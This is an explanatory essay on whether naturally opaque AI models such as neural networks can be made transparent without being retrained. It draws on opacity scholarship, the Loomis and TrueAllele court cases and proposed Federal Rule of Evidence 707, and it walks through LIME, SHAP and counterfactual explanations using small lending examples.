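# Can naturally opaque AI models be made transparent without changing them?

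## What makes an AI model naturally opaque, and what would count as making it transparent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is naturally opaque if it stays hard to understand even for specialists who can inspect every part of it. The term "natural opacity" comes from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. It applies above all to neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to screen job applicants, judge creditworthiness and set insurance premiums. A person turned down by such a system may want to know why, and so may a court. If the system is a neural network, often nobody can explain the decision, including the engineers who built it.

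Some researchers respond to opacity by building models simple enough to understand from the start. Others leave the trained model as it is and apply tools afterwards to try to work out what it computes. Whether these tools can succeed depends a good deal on what "opaque", "unchanged" and "transparent" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

### Three kinds of opacity

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, defines opacity as being difficult to understand or explain, and he traces it to three causes. Proprietary opacity occurs when an owner keeps a system's workings secret, usually to protect an investment. His main example is COMPAS, the program that scored a defendant's risk of reoffending in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. Complex opacity occurs when a system takes specialist skill to follow, often because many people have added to it over the years, though a specialist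 can in principle explain it. In his view, the law can deal with both fairly easily, since a judge can order disclosure or call an expert. Natural opacity is different because a system may remain unexplained even with full disclosure and expert help. His example is AlphaGo, whose programmers could not explain the strategies it used to beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

Chesterman's texts differ in how strongly they state this claim. The abstract of his working paper calls some deep learning methods, which use neural networks with many layers, "impossible to explain in a manner that humans can comprehend". *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, a short restatement of his 2021 journal article, likewise describes processes that are impossible to understand. But the summary of *Opacity* (2021), a chapter in his book *We, the Robots?*, says "difficult or impossible". If explanation is only difficult,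 how far people can get is an empirical question, whereas if it is impossible, no tool will help and the only thing left to discuss is where to tolerate such systems. The working paper seems to leave room for the weaker reading, since its possible responses to natural opacity include "novel forms of 'explanation'", as well as accepting that some machine decisions have no explanation and keeping machines away from some decisions altogether.

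Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity before Chesterman did, in a 2016 paper on machine learning. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a blog post that summarises her argument, labels them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. They match Chesterman's three kinds only roughly. Intentional opacity covers trade secrets, but also governments that hide how they pick out likely terrorists or tax cheats for fear that people will game the system. Illiterate opacity arises because most people cannot read code, whereas Chesterman's complex opacity comes at least partly from the system itself. Intrinsic opacity is close to natural opacity. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between mathematical optimization over very many dimensions and the way people reason. The blog post concludes that the only way to deal with it is to redesign the system so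 that it no longer relies on opaque mechanisms, which would mean that tools for studying an unchanged model could not solve the problem.

The lists also disagree about messy code. Chesterman classes programs that large teams have patched together over years as complex, so an expert can sort them out. The blog post classes them as intrinsically opaque, and that choice has some merit. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, discusses climate models, which scientists assemble from many smaller models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the pieces run together, programmers add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical motive. Creel cites the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who think that for some of these models nobody will ever work out how much each component contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. So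 people can write a program by hand that even experts can't understand. The line between complex and natural opacity is therefore blurrier than Chesterman's scheme suggests, but it is still worth keeping, because a learned system never had a human design to recover.

The three-way division is still in use. In the June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone separates technical complexity, a literacy gap and deliberate secrecy, and warns that "hard to explain fully" differs from "impossible to scrutinise at all". Engineers who cannot say why a system produced a certain output can still report what data went in, how often it errs and how they tested it. Cofone thinks institutions often blame complexity when the real obstacle is secrecy. That caution is useful, although a rejected applicant cannot learn from an error rate why the system rejected her.

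### Why reading the weights does not give a reason

A neural network is a long calculation. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, first becomes a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. Each unit that does this is called a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, where the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next and the last layer produces the output. The activations change with the input, but the weights stay the same.

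A network's weights typically start out random, and large language models have billions of them. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. No person picks any particular weight, and ordinary training doesn't favour weights that a person could read.

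Suppose a lender considers two facts about an applicant: whether she has a steady income, and whether she has missed a payment before. The lender could use a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether she has missed a payment. If she has, the lender refuses her. If she hasn't, the second question is whether she has a steady income, and the lender approves her if she does and refuses her if she doesn't. When an applicant who has missed a payment is refused, anyone reading the tree can see why.

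Now take a small network that gives the same answers. Let I be 1 for a steady income and 0 for none, and let M be 1 for a missed payment and 0 for none. The network has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and the lender approves when the score is above zero:

- *a* = the larger of 0 and (1.5 × I − 0.8 × M + 0.3)
- *b* = the larger of 0 and (0.6 × I + 1.4 × M − 0.2)
- score = 1.1 × *a* − 0.9 × *b* − 0.7

| Steady income | Missed payment | *a* | *b* | Score | Result |
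|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.3 | 0 | −0.37 | refuse |
| yes | no | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 | approve |
| no | yes | 0 | 1.2 | −1.78 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.22 | refuse |

We can inspect every step in the refusal of the applicant in the last row (1.1 − 1.62 − 0.7 = −1.22). But none of the nine numbers in the formulas means "missed payment, therefore refuse". A steady income raises both *a*, which helps her, and *b*, which hurts her. It is hard to say what *b* stands for. The individual values are not essential either, because doubling the three numbers in the formula for *a* and halving the 1.1 to 0.55 leaves every score unchanged.

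The table helps the reader here because its four rows cover every possible applicant and make the rule easy to see. But with thirty yes-or-no facts, the table would need more than a billion rows, and for a network that takes in text or images, nobody could write it out. Even a complete table would show only what the network does with each applicant, not how *a* and *b* produce that result.

Trees are not always more transparent than networks. The trees in Chesterman's contrast have rules that someone specified in advance, and a footnote in his working paper excludes trees that a computer learns from data. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a deep enough tree, or a long enough list of rules, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In line with this, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison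 of models meant to be readable, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them readable.

Simple formulas can also mislead. A linear model just adds up weighted inputs, but its weights don't always show how much each input matters. In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. So natural opacity comes in degrees, increasing as a model gets larger and as its parts stop corresponding to anything people have a name for.

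### What "without changing the model" permits

A model counts as unchanged here if its weights and its outputs in ordinary use stay the same while people study it. Investigators may query the model with inputs they choose, read its activations and intervene temporarily, for instance by setting one neuron to zero during a single run to see what difference it makes. They may also train a second model to imitate the first one's answers, sort its activations into recognisable items or describe them in words. They may not retrain the model, fine-tune it (continue its training on a smaller set of chosen examples) or replace it with another model.

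There are two reasons to draw the line here. First, a person who asks why a system refused her a loan last March is asking about the model that ran then, and a retrained version may work differently inside even where it gives the same answers. Second, leaving the model unchanged preserves its predictive accuracy, which Lipton counts as an advantage of explaining opaque models after the fact.

Some cases sit awkwardly on the line:

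- A lender might train a small decision tree to copy a network's answers. The tree is an explanation, good or bad, for as long as the network makes the decisions. Once the lender uses the tree to decide, it has replaced the model.
- Researchers might fine-tune a copy and leave the original alone. The original is unchanged, but whatever they learn from the copy needs separate evidence before it counts as knowledge of the original.
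- Researchers might splice a second network into the model, so that an approximation flows onward in place of the real activations. This can shift the outputs. It passes as an experiment and fails as a permanent fitting.
- Asking a language model to explain an answer it has already given is just another query. Instructing it to write out its reasoning before it answers leaves every weight alone, yet the answer itself may come out differently. Written-out reasoning therefore belongs to the unchanged model only where the model already works that way in ordinary use.

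### What "transparent" can mean

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. For the toy lender, that would be "approve people with a steady income and no missed payment". Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm, which for the lender means knowing what *a* and *b* each contribute and how they combine. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the machine and the data. Her example is telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the measurements, which someone who studied only the algorithm or the code would never discover.

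Knowing why a model produced one particular output is closer to a small piece of functional transparency than to run transparency, and Creel classifies it that way. The refused applicant's case shows that run transparency doesn't guarantee this knowledge, since a complete record of her run exists but contains no reason for the refusal.

Creel argues that any of the three can be present without the others. She rejects the philosopher Paul Humphreys's suggestion that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. For a long program, this could take more than a human lifetime, and a person who finished might still not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. Neural networks are the clearest example. Given the weights and an input, an investigator can trace the response of every neuron and predict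 the final classification, at least in a smaller network, but still be unable to say why the network classifies correctly, because they don't know what algorithm it has learned.

The strictest kind of transparency on Lipton's list is simulatability, which a model has if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits are tight enough that people can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. Decomposability requires that each input, weight and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution for linear models, but not for deep networks. Anyone with a pencil can simulate the toy lender's network, yet its middle neurons have no intuitive meaning, so working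 through a model by hand does not guarantee finding a reason for its output. Creel adds that following one input to its output would not be enough anyway, since a model may have a few paths that are easy to follow and many that are impenetrable.

Other philosophers classify opacity differently, and Doboszewski and Elder (2026) review several of their schemes in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. One, from Florian Boge, separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. Tools for unchanged models mostly address what it has learned, since researchers apply them after training. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method if independent methods provide checks on its results. They may well be right, but knowing that a model is reliable is different from knowing how it works, and it should not count as making the model transparent.

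### Faithfulness and intelligibility

Any explanation of a model should be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computes, and intelligible, meaning that the people who need it can follow it. Either is easy to achieve alone. A printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful, but it is useless to almost everyone. Anyone can understand "The computer weighed your circumstances", but that explanation gives almost no information about what the model computed.

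Creel's medical example shows the tension between faithfulness and intelligibility. Some diagnostic systems weigh hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, none of which matches a symptom that a doctor would name. A tool called LIME measures how such a system's answers vary across cases close to one patient's and fits a much simpler formula to that pattern. The doctor then sees a short list of reasons for the diagnosis, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue for flu. The list reflects which features mattered to the diagnosis, and a doctor can use it to catch oddities, such as a toe injury that counts towards short-sightedness. But the system itself did not reach its diagnosis through a short formula based on named symptoms. Creel credits LIME with real, partial transparency and also calls the result an "ersatz explanation" wrapped around the program's true functioning. Both descriptions seem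 fair. A step-by-step record of the system's actual process would be more faithful, but she thinks it would be useless to doctors. Because intelligibility depends on the reader, the engineers who maintain the system might still want that record.

Another problem, besides length, is that a network's categories can differ from the human categories with the same names. Researchers at Google generated images to show what a network responded to when it classified something as a dumbbell, and the dumbbells in the images had arms attached. The researchers treated this as a mistake and suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone lifting it. But for the network's task, an arm was good evidence of a dumbbell. An explanation that used "dumbbell" in its ordinary sense would therefore have been easy to understand but slightly false.

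Lipton warns that developers who optimise for intelligibility could, deliberately or not, end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". He describes a system in which one model plays a game and another learns to explain the strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. The resulting explanations may not describe what the playing model does. He notes that people already give misleading explanations of this kind. Admissions officers, for example, have cited "leadership" or "originality" for choices that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Chesterman finds a similar difficulty in law. France requires its administrative bodies to give information about their algorithms in "intelligible form". He calls it exceedingly difficult to produce an explanation that is complete and that an average person can follow, especially when it must also protect trade secrets and not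 help people to game the system.

The two demands may not conflict, because a short description can be faithful if the thing it describes has a simple pattern at the right level, as the lender's nine numbers do. Whether a large trained network can be described this way depends largely on whether it contains such patterns or its behaviour is the sum of very many small influences that no summary captures. The answer could differ between networks, and between questions about the same network.

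Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interretable to define the term first, and anyone who offers an after-the-fact explanation to state its purpose and show evidence that it serves that purpose. By that standard, a claim that a tool makes an unchanged model transparent should specify what the tool provides: the overall algorithm, the work of the parts, the reason for one output, or a model that a person could run by hand. The claim should also specify which models it covers, since success on a network with nine weights is little evidence of success on one with billions. It also needs to be tested, because a false account can read as smoothly as a true one. Anyone can check an explanation of the toy lender against its four-row table, but large networks have no such table, so researchers have to find or construct cases where they already know the right answer by other means.

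## How does law deal with secret and complicated systems, and where do its methods stop?

Courts dealt with secret recipes and complicated machinery long before neural networks existed, and most of the tools they use on software date from then. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a process called discovery, and a judge can order a party to comply if it refuses. A party can also subpoena an outsider, such as the company that sold the software. If the owner objects that the material is a trade secret, the judge can issue a protective order. Only named people, usually the lawyers and their experts, may then see the material, and they face penalties if they pass it on.

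A judge can refuse to let a jury hear a method's results if nobody will reveal how the method works. US federal courts and many states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), which requires the judge to check whether an expert's method is reliable, for instance by asking how often it errs and whether other scientists have tested it. Some states keep the older *Frye* test, under which the judge asks whether scientists in the field generally accept the method. A judge could exclude a secret method's results under either test, though judges have sometimes admitted the output of secret software because studies showed that it performed well.

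Regulators can demand information without a lawsuit. Bank examiners can call for a lender's records, and the European Union's AI Act (2024) provides for authorities to see the training data of high-risk systems. They can also see the source code if testing has not settled whether a system complies and they need the code to decide.

When a system is complicated, judges turn to experts. Each side may hire its own, and a US federal judge may appoint a neutral one, though few do. The expert reads the code, runs the program, writes a report and answers questions from the other side's lawyers.

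### *State v. Loomis*

Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in February 2013 after a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car, but he denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge ordered a background report, which included a risk assessment from COMPAS.

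Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes COMPAS, a risk assessment based on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It produces three scores from one to ten, for the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently. The scores reflect how people with similar histories have behaved, so they do not predict what a particular person will do. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

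Loomis could read the assessment, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (twelve). But he could not find out how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method and the weight of each factor as trade secrets. The two sides disagreed about how the program used a defendant's gender. Loomis thought gender was a risk factor, while the state thought COMPAS used it only to compare men with men and women with women. An expert for the defence testified that the judge didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

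Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the secrecy kept him from checking the accuracy of information used against him, that group data had denied him an individual sentence, and that the use of gender was improper. The justices unanimously denied his request. Bradley reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could correct any wrong answers in it, or point to other facts that made the scores look mistaken. The trial judge had also said after sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

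The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. And any background report with a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge in writing that:

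- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
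- the developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Bradley's point about correcting the answers seems to me a weak reply to the complaint about secrecy. If the formula had counted the same arrests twice, Loomis could have confirmed all 21 answers without discovering the mistake.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake, since the court could have taken the company's financial interest into account when it read the brief.

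The main obstacle in *Loomis* was that Northpointe kept the full COMPAS formula secret. Its 2015 guide for practitioners described the violence score as a weighted sum of a few items, including age, age at first arrest and history of violence, and left out only the weights. With those weights and the scores for each item, a lawyer could have calculated the sum by hand. Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. The study doesn't show how COMPAS works, but it gives little reason to think that an expert with the full formula would have been unable to understand it.

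### Winning access, or keeping the evidence out

Other courts have been tougher on secrecy, sometimes at a defendant's expense. In *People v. Fortin* (2017), a California appeal court upheld the exclusion of the Abel Assessment, a test meant to measure sexual interest in children. The defendant, charged with sexual offences against a child, had wanted to use it in his favour. The test's developer had kept the formula secret, so other scientists could not check it.

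Houston's school district used software from a private company, SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. The method was secret, yet the scores could be grounds for dismissal. Teachers could not recalculate their scores. When one asked about an error, the district said that correcting it would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward but did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm and people cannot check the results, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could independently verify.

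*State v. Pickett* (2021) shows a court combining disclosure with expertise. Prosecutors in a New Jersey murder case wanted to use TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect contributed to a mixture of several people's DNA. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence inspect the source code on strict terms, including a million-dollar liability for leaks. The company's founder calculated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The appeal court still ordered the company to give the defence's experts access under a protective order, before the trial judge decided whether the program was reliable enough to use.

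There was already evidence that reading a program's code could reveal problems. In 2016 a federal judge in New York, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city's crime laboratory to show a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations and that the user might not know. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound, but the two sides could now argue about specific code.

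### Is there really nothing new here?

Chesterman's view that the law can already cope with secrecy and complexity holds up well as a claim about what courts can do. The program in *Pickett* was both secret and enormous, and the court did not need to invent any new law to deal with it.

Chesterman's account is too optimistic about what courts actually do. In the case he opens with, the formula remained a trade secret and a written warning took the place of disclosure. *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, documents the wider pattern. One of its main examples is a California murder case against Martell Chubbs. The trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, but an appeal court reversed the order in 2015 because it thought the defence had not shown that it needed the code. It is hard for the defence to show which part of a program matters without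 first reading it.

Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a special privilege for trade secrets. Companies need protection from competitors, and criminal defendants are not usually competitors. A protective order can deal with the remaining risk of leaks. She points out that companies suing each other often get to inspect one another's code under such orders, so a privilege in criminal cases can leave a defendant worse off than a business rival.

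Developers reply that a leak could ruin a company with one main product, and that software should be judged by running it on cases with known answers. They have a point about testing, since researchers learned a good deal about COMPAS without its formula, although Bradley recounts that their findings conflicted. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found the general score acceptable but not the violence score. In Florida, ProPublica found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white defendants, but Northpointe disputed the analysis.

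But a test can miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases, and the New York expert found a fault by reading the code. Wexler's argument is stronger when someone's liberty is at stake and a protective order is available. Secrecy and complexity still cause injustice, mainly because judges don't always use the powers they have and because a defendant may not be able to pay somebody to read 170,000 lines of code.

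Those powers work on a program like TrueAllele because people wrote it. An expert can ask what a line of code is for and compare it with the published method, and the programmer can testify about it. People also write the code around a trained network, but no programmer can testify to what a given weight is for.

### Proposed Rule 707

The judges and lawyers who draft the US federal rules of evidence have encountered this difference. In Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Judge Richard Sullivan, a member of the drafting committee, worries that there may be "no witness who's able to explain how the machine can learn". He added that such a machine might still be reliable, but that courts could not apply the usual *Daubert* analysis to it.

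The committee began with a narrower gap in Rule 702, under which judges screen expert witnesses' opinions for reliability. If an expert relies on an AI system, the judge can examine that too. But it isn't clear that the rule applies if a party instead calls someone who merely typed in a question and printed the answer. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to the printout. Some critics feared that this would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

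Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and drew more than 70 written responses (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) calls the response mixed. Some commenters saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others thought the problem was already arising, especially in criminal cases. Most found the original phrase "machine-generated" too broad. The committee's revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and adds a duty to notify the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

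The draft note that accompanies the rule deals directly with natural opacity. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. This is sensible for evidence, because a court that wants to know whether two fingerprints match can use a dependable answer even if it doesn't know how the machine arrived at it. But a system could satisfy the proposed rule and remain as opaque as before.

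Rule 707 is still only a proposal. On May 7, 2026, the drafting committee decided to consult technical experts before seeking comment on the revised version. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's blog post, reports that the parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the drafting committee met again in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. The rule may never be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

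### A lender hands over everything

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan, and she sues to find out why. The lender bought its scoring system from a vendor whose contract forbids disclosure. The system collects data from several credit agencies, cleans it with scripts that different teams have written over the years, and feeds the result to a neural network. The system is opaque in all three ways, because the contract keeps it secret, the scripts make it complex, and the network is naturally opaque.

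The judge deals with the secrecy by ordering the lender and the vendor to hand over the weights, code and training data under a protective order. The applicant's expert then spends some weeks on the scripts, which are messy but comprehensible, and can chart where each piece of data comes from and what happens to it.

The questions for judges in the draft note to Rule 707 concern evidence in court, but they also make a good plan for the expert's remaining task, examining the network. They cover whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators have had access, and whether the opposing side knows enough about how and why the process works.

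The expert can make progress on most of these. When the expert runs the woman's application through the network, it scores 0.41, below the 0.50 needed for approval. The lender's records show the same score, which confirms that the expert has the right model. The code shows that the network receives 200 facts about each applicant, including postcode but not ethnicity. The training data contain very few people under 25, which would matter if the woman were 23.

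Next, the expert tries the network on 10,000 past loans that played no part in its training. Borrowers repaid 9,000 of them and defaulted on 1,000. The results are:

| | Network would approve | Network would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 8,100 | 900 |
| Borrower defaulted | 400 | 600 |

The network would have refused one in ten of the borrowers who repaid. Of the 1,500 people it would have refused, 900, or 60 per cent, repaid. The lender has no repayment records for people it turned away, who may differ from those it accepted, but the figures are still useful evidence about its policy. The expert can also work out the same rates separately for men and women, or for different age groups, and can test how the network treats invented applicants.

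None of this explains why the network refused the woman. She knows that many people with scores like hers would have repaid, but not whether she would have or what counted against her. This is close to the warning about group data in *Loomis*, but Loomis would have had less difficulty if Northpointe had released its weights. Here the expert already has the weights and, as with the toy lender, the arithmetic behind the 0.41 would not show which consideration decided the case.

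Chesterman worries that opaque systems can lead to inferior decisions, hide impermissible ones, such as those based on race, and make some decisions illegitimate because the process matters as much as the answer. Error rates help measure the quality of the lender's decisions, but they are weaker evidence of whether those decisions are permissible. Suppose the expert finds that applicants from one postcode get lower scores than people with the same finances elsewhere. The network may be using the postcode as a clue to local house prices or, in combination with other facts, as a stand-in for ethnicity. Both explanations could fit every case the expert has tried, and a court might treat them very differently. To tell them apart, the expert would need more cases in which house prices and ethnicity vary separately, or a way to read what the network computes internally.

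The file of weights does not help the applicant on the question of legitimacy. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar difficulty in 2025, when it held that merely giving someone a complex formula does not meet the duty to explain an automated decision. The judge in her case could still forbid the lender to use the network, much as the Houston judge was willing to see the district's policy overturned. A human loan officer might then make a new decision, but the reason for the original refusal would remain unknown.

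## What can be learned from a model's inputs and outputs alone?

The expert who examined the lender's network could run it on any applicant, real or invented. One way to find out why it gave the woman 0.41 is to change something in her application, run the network again and see whether the score changes. But an application with 200 facts has far more variations than anyone could try. Several widely used tools are methods for choosing which variations to run and summarizing the results in a readable form.

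In their basic form, these tools use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they don't need access to its weights and also work on any other kind of model. Some produce a feature attribution, a score for each input that reflects how much it contributed to the output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

### Local surrogates

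LIME, the tool in Creel's medical example, shows which features mattered to a single prediction by fitting a local surrogate, a simple formula that imitates the model only for similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave almost like a weighted sum in a small region. LIME works as follows:

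1. Describe the case as a list of items that a person would recognise, such as the words in a document or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make several thousand variants of the case by removing items at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using only a few items (ten, in many of the original experiments).

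In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's output for variant z, π(z) is the variant's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The first part measures how badly the simple formula fits the model nearby. The second keeps the formula short enough to read.

LIME's user must choose how wide the neighbourhood is, how many items to allow and what "removing" an item means. Because the variants are random, two runs can give different answers. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME cannot explain some behaviour at any setting. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain the label, and if its output is strongly nonlinear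 even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit well. Users can measure how poor the fit is.

### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the difference between the model's score for this applicant and its score for a baseline, such as an average applicant.

The answer comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with the baseline and switch its features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the output. The size of a change can depend on which features have already switched, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For feature *i* out of *M* features, that gives

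φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have switched. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning additive scores has three properties:

- The scores, added to the baseline output, equal the model's actual output.
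- A feature that is missing from the case scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

This is a strong argument for Shapley values over other ways of dividing up the difference, but it does not show that such a division gives people the information they want.

Shapley values can rarely be calculated exactly, since *M* features have 2ᴹ combinations. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of these combinations and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, much as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the sum's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Most models can't accept a missing value, so KernelSHAP fills in absent features with values from other people's records. If it treats the features as independent, it may run the model on impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old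 who has held a mortgage for thirty years.

### Two lenders with one explanation

Suppose two lenders consider only whether an applicant has a good income and a good credit history. Lender A gives a score of 1 to applicants with both and 0 to everyone else. Lender B gives half a point for each.

| Good income | Good credit history | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.5 |
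| no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an applicant has both income and credit history, and the baseline has neither. At Lender A, switching income first adds 0, and then switching credit history adds 1. In the other order, credit history adds 0 and income adds 1, so each averages 0.5. At Lender B, each adds 0.5 in either order. Both features therefore have a Shapley value of 0.5 at both lenders.

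But if she lost her good credit history, her score would fall to 0 at Lender A and to 0.5 at Lender B. Someone who took the explanation to mean "a good credit history is worth half a point" would be right about B and wrong about A. The same values would fit a third lender that gives a full point to anyone with either factor, where she could lose one and keep her score.

The explanation consists of three numbers (the baseline score and two Shapley values), while the table has four rows. With thirty yes-or-no facts, it would be 31 numbers against more than a billion rows. Changing the baseline separates these two lenders but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose nine in ten applicants have a good income, half have a good credit history, and the two are unrelated. Measured against that population, income and credit history score 0.075 and 0.475 at Lender A, and 0.05 and 0.25 at Lender B. Some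 other pair of lenders would now share an explanation, because three numbers still can't determine four. The scores for Lender A are also easy to misread. Both factors are equally necessary there, and income scores lower only because most people have it. (An impossibility theorem for feature attribution, discussed later, makes a more general point of this kind.)

LIME's result depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If all four rows count equally, LIME also gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both lenders, but for Lender A the fitted formula is off by 0.25 on every score in the table, which a careful user would take as a warning. As the neighbourhood shrinks, Lender A's numbers both rise towards 1, while Lender B's stay at 0.5.

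### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people how their circumstances would have had to differ for a decision to change. For example, a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 might be told that they would have got it with £45,000. The researchers want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. They think none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic.

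To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered case x′ that gets the desired output y′ and differs as little as possible from the real case x. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the real case. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Using this measure tends to leave most features unchanged, so the resulting statement is short.

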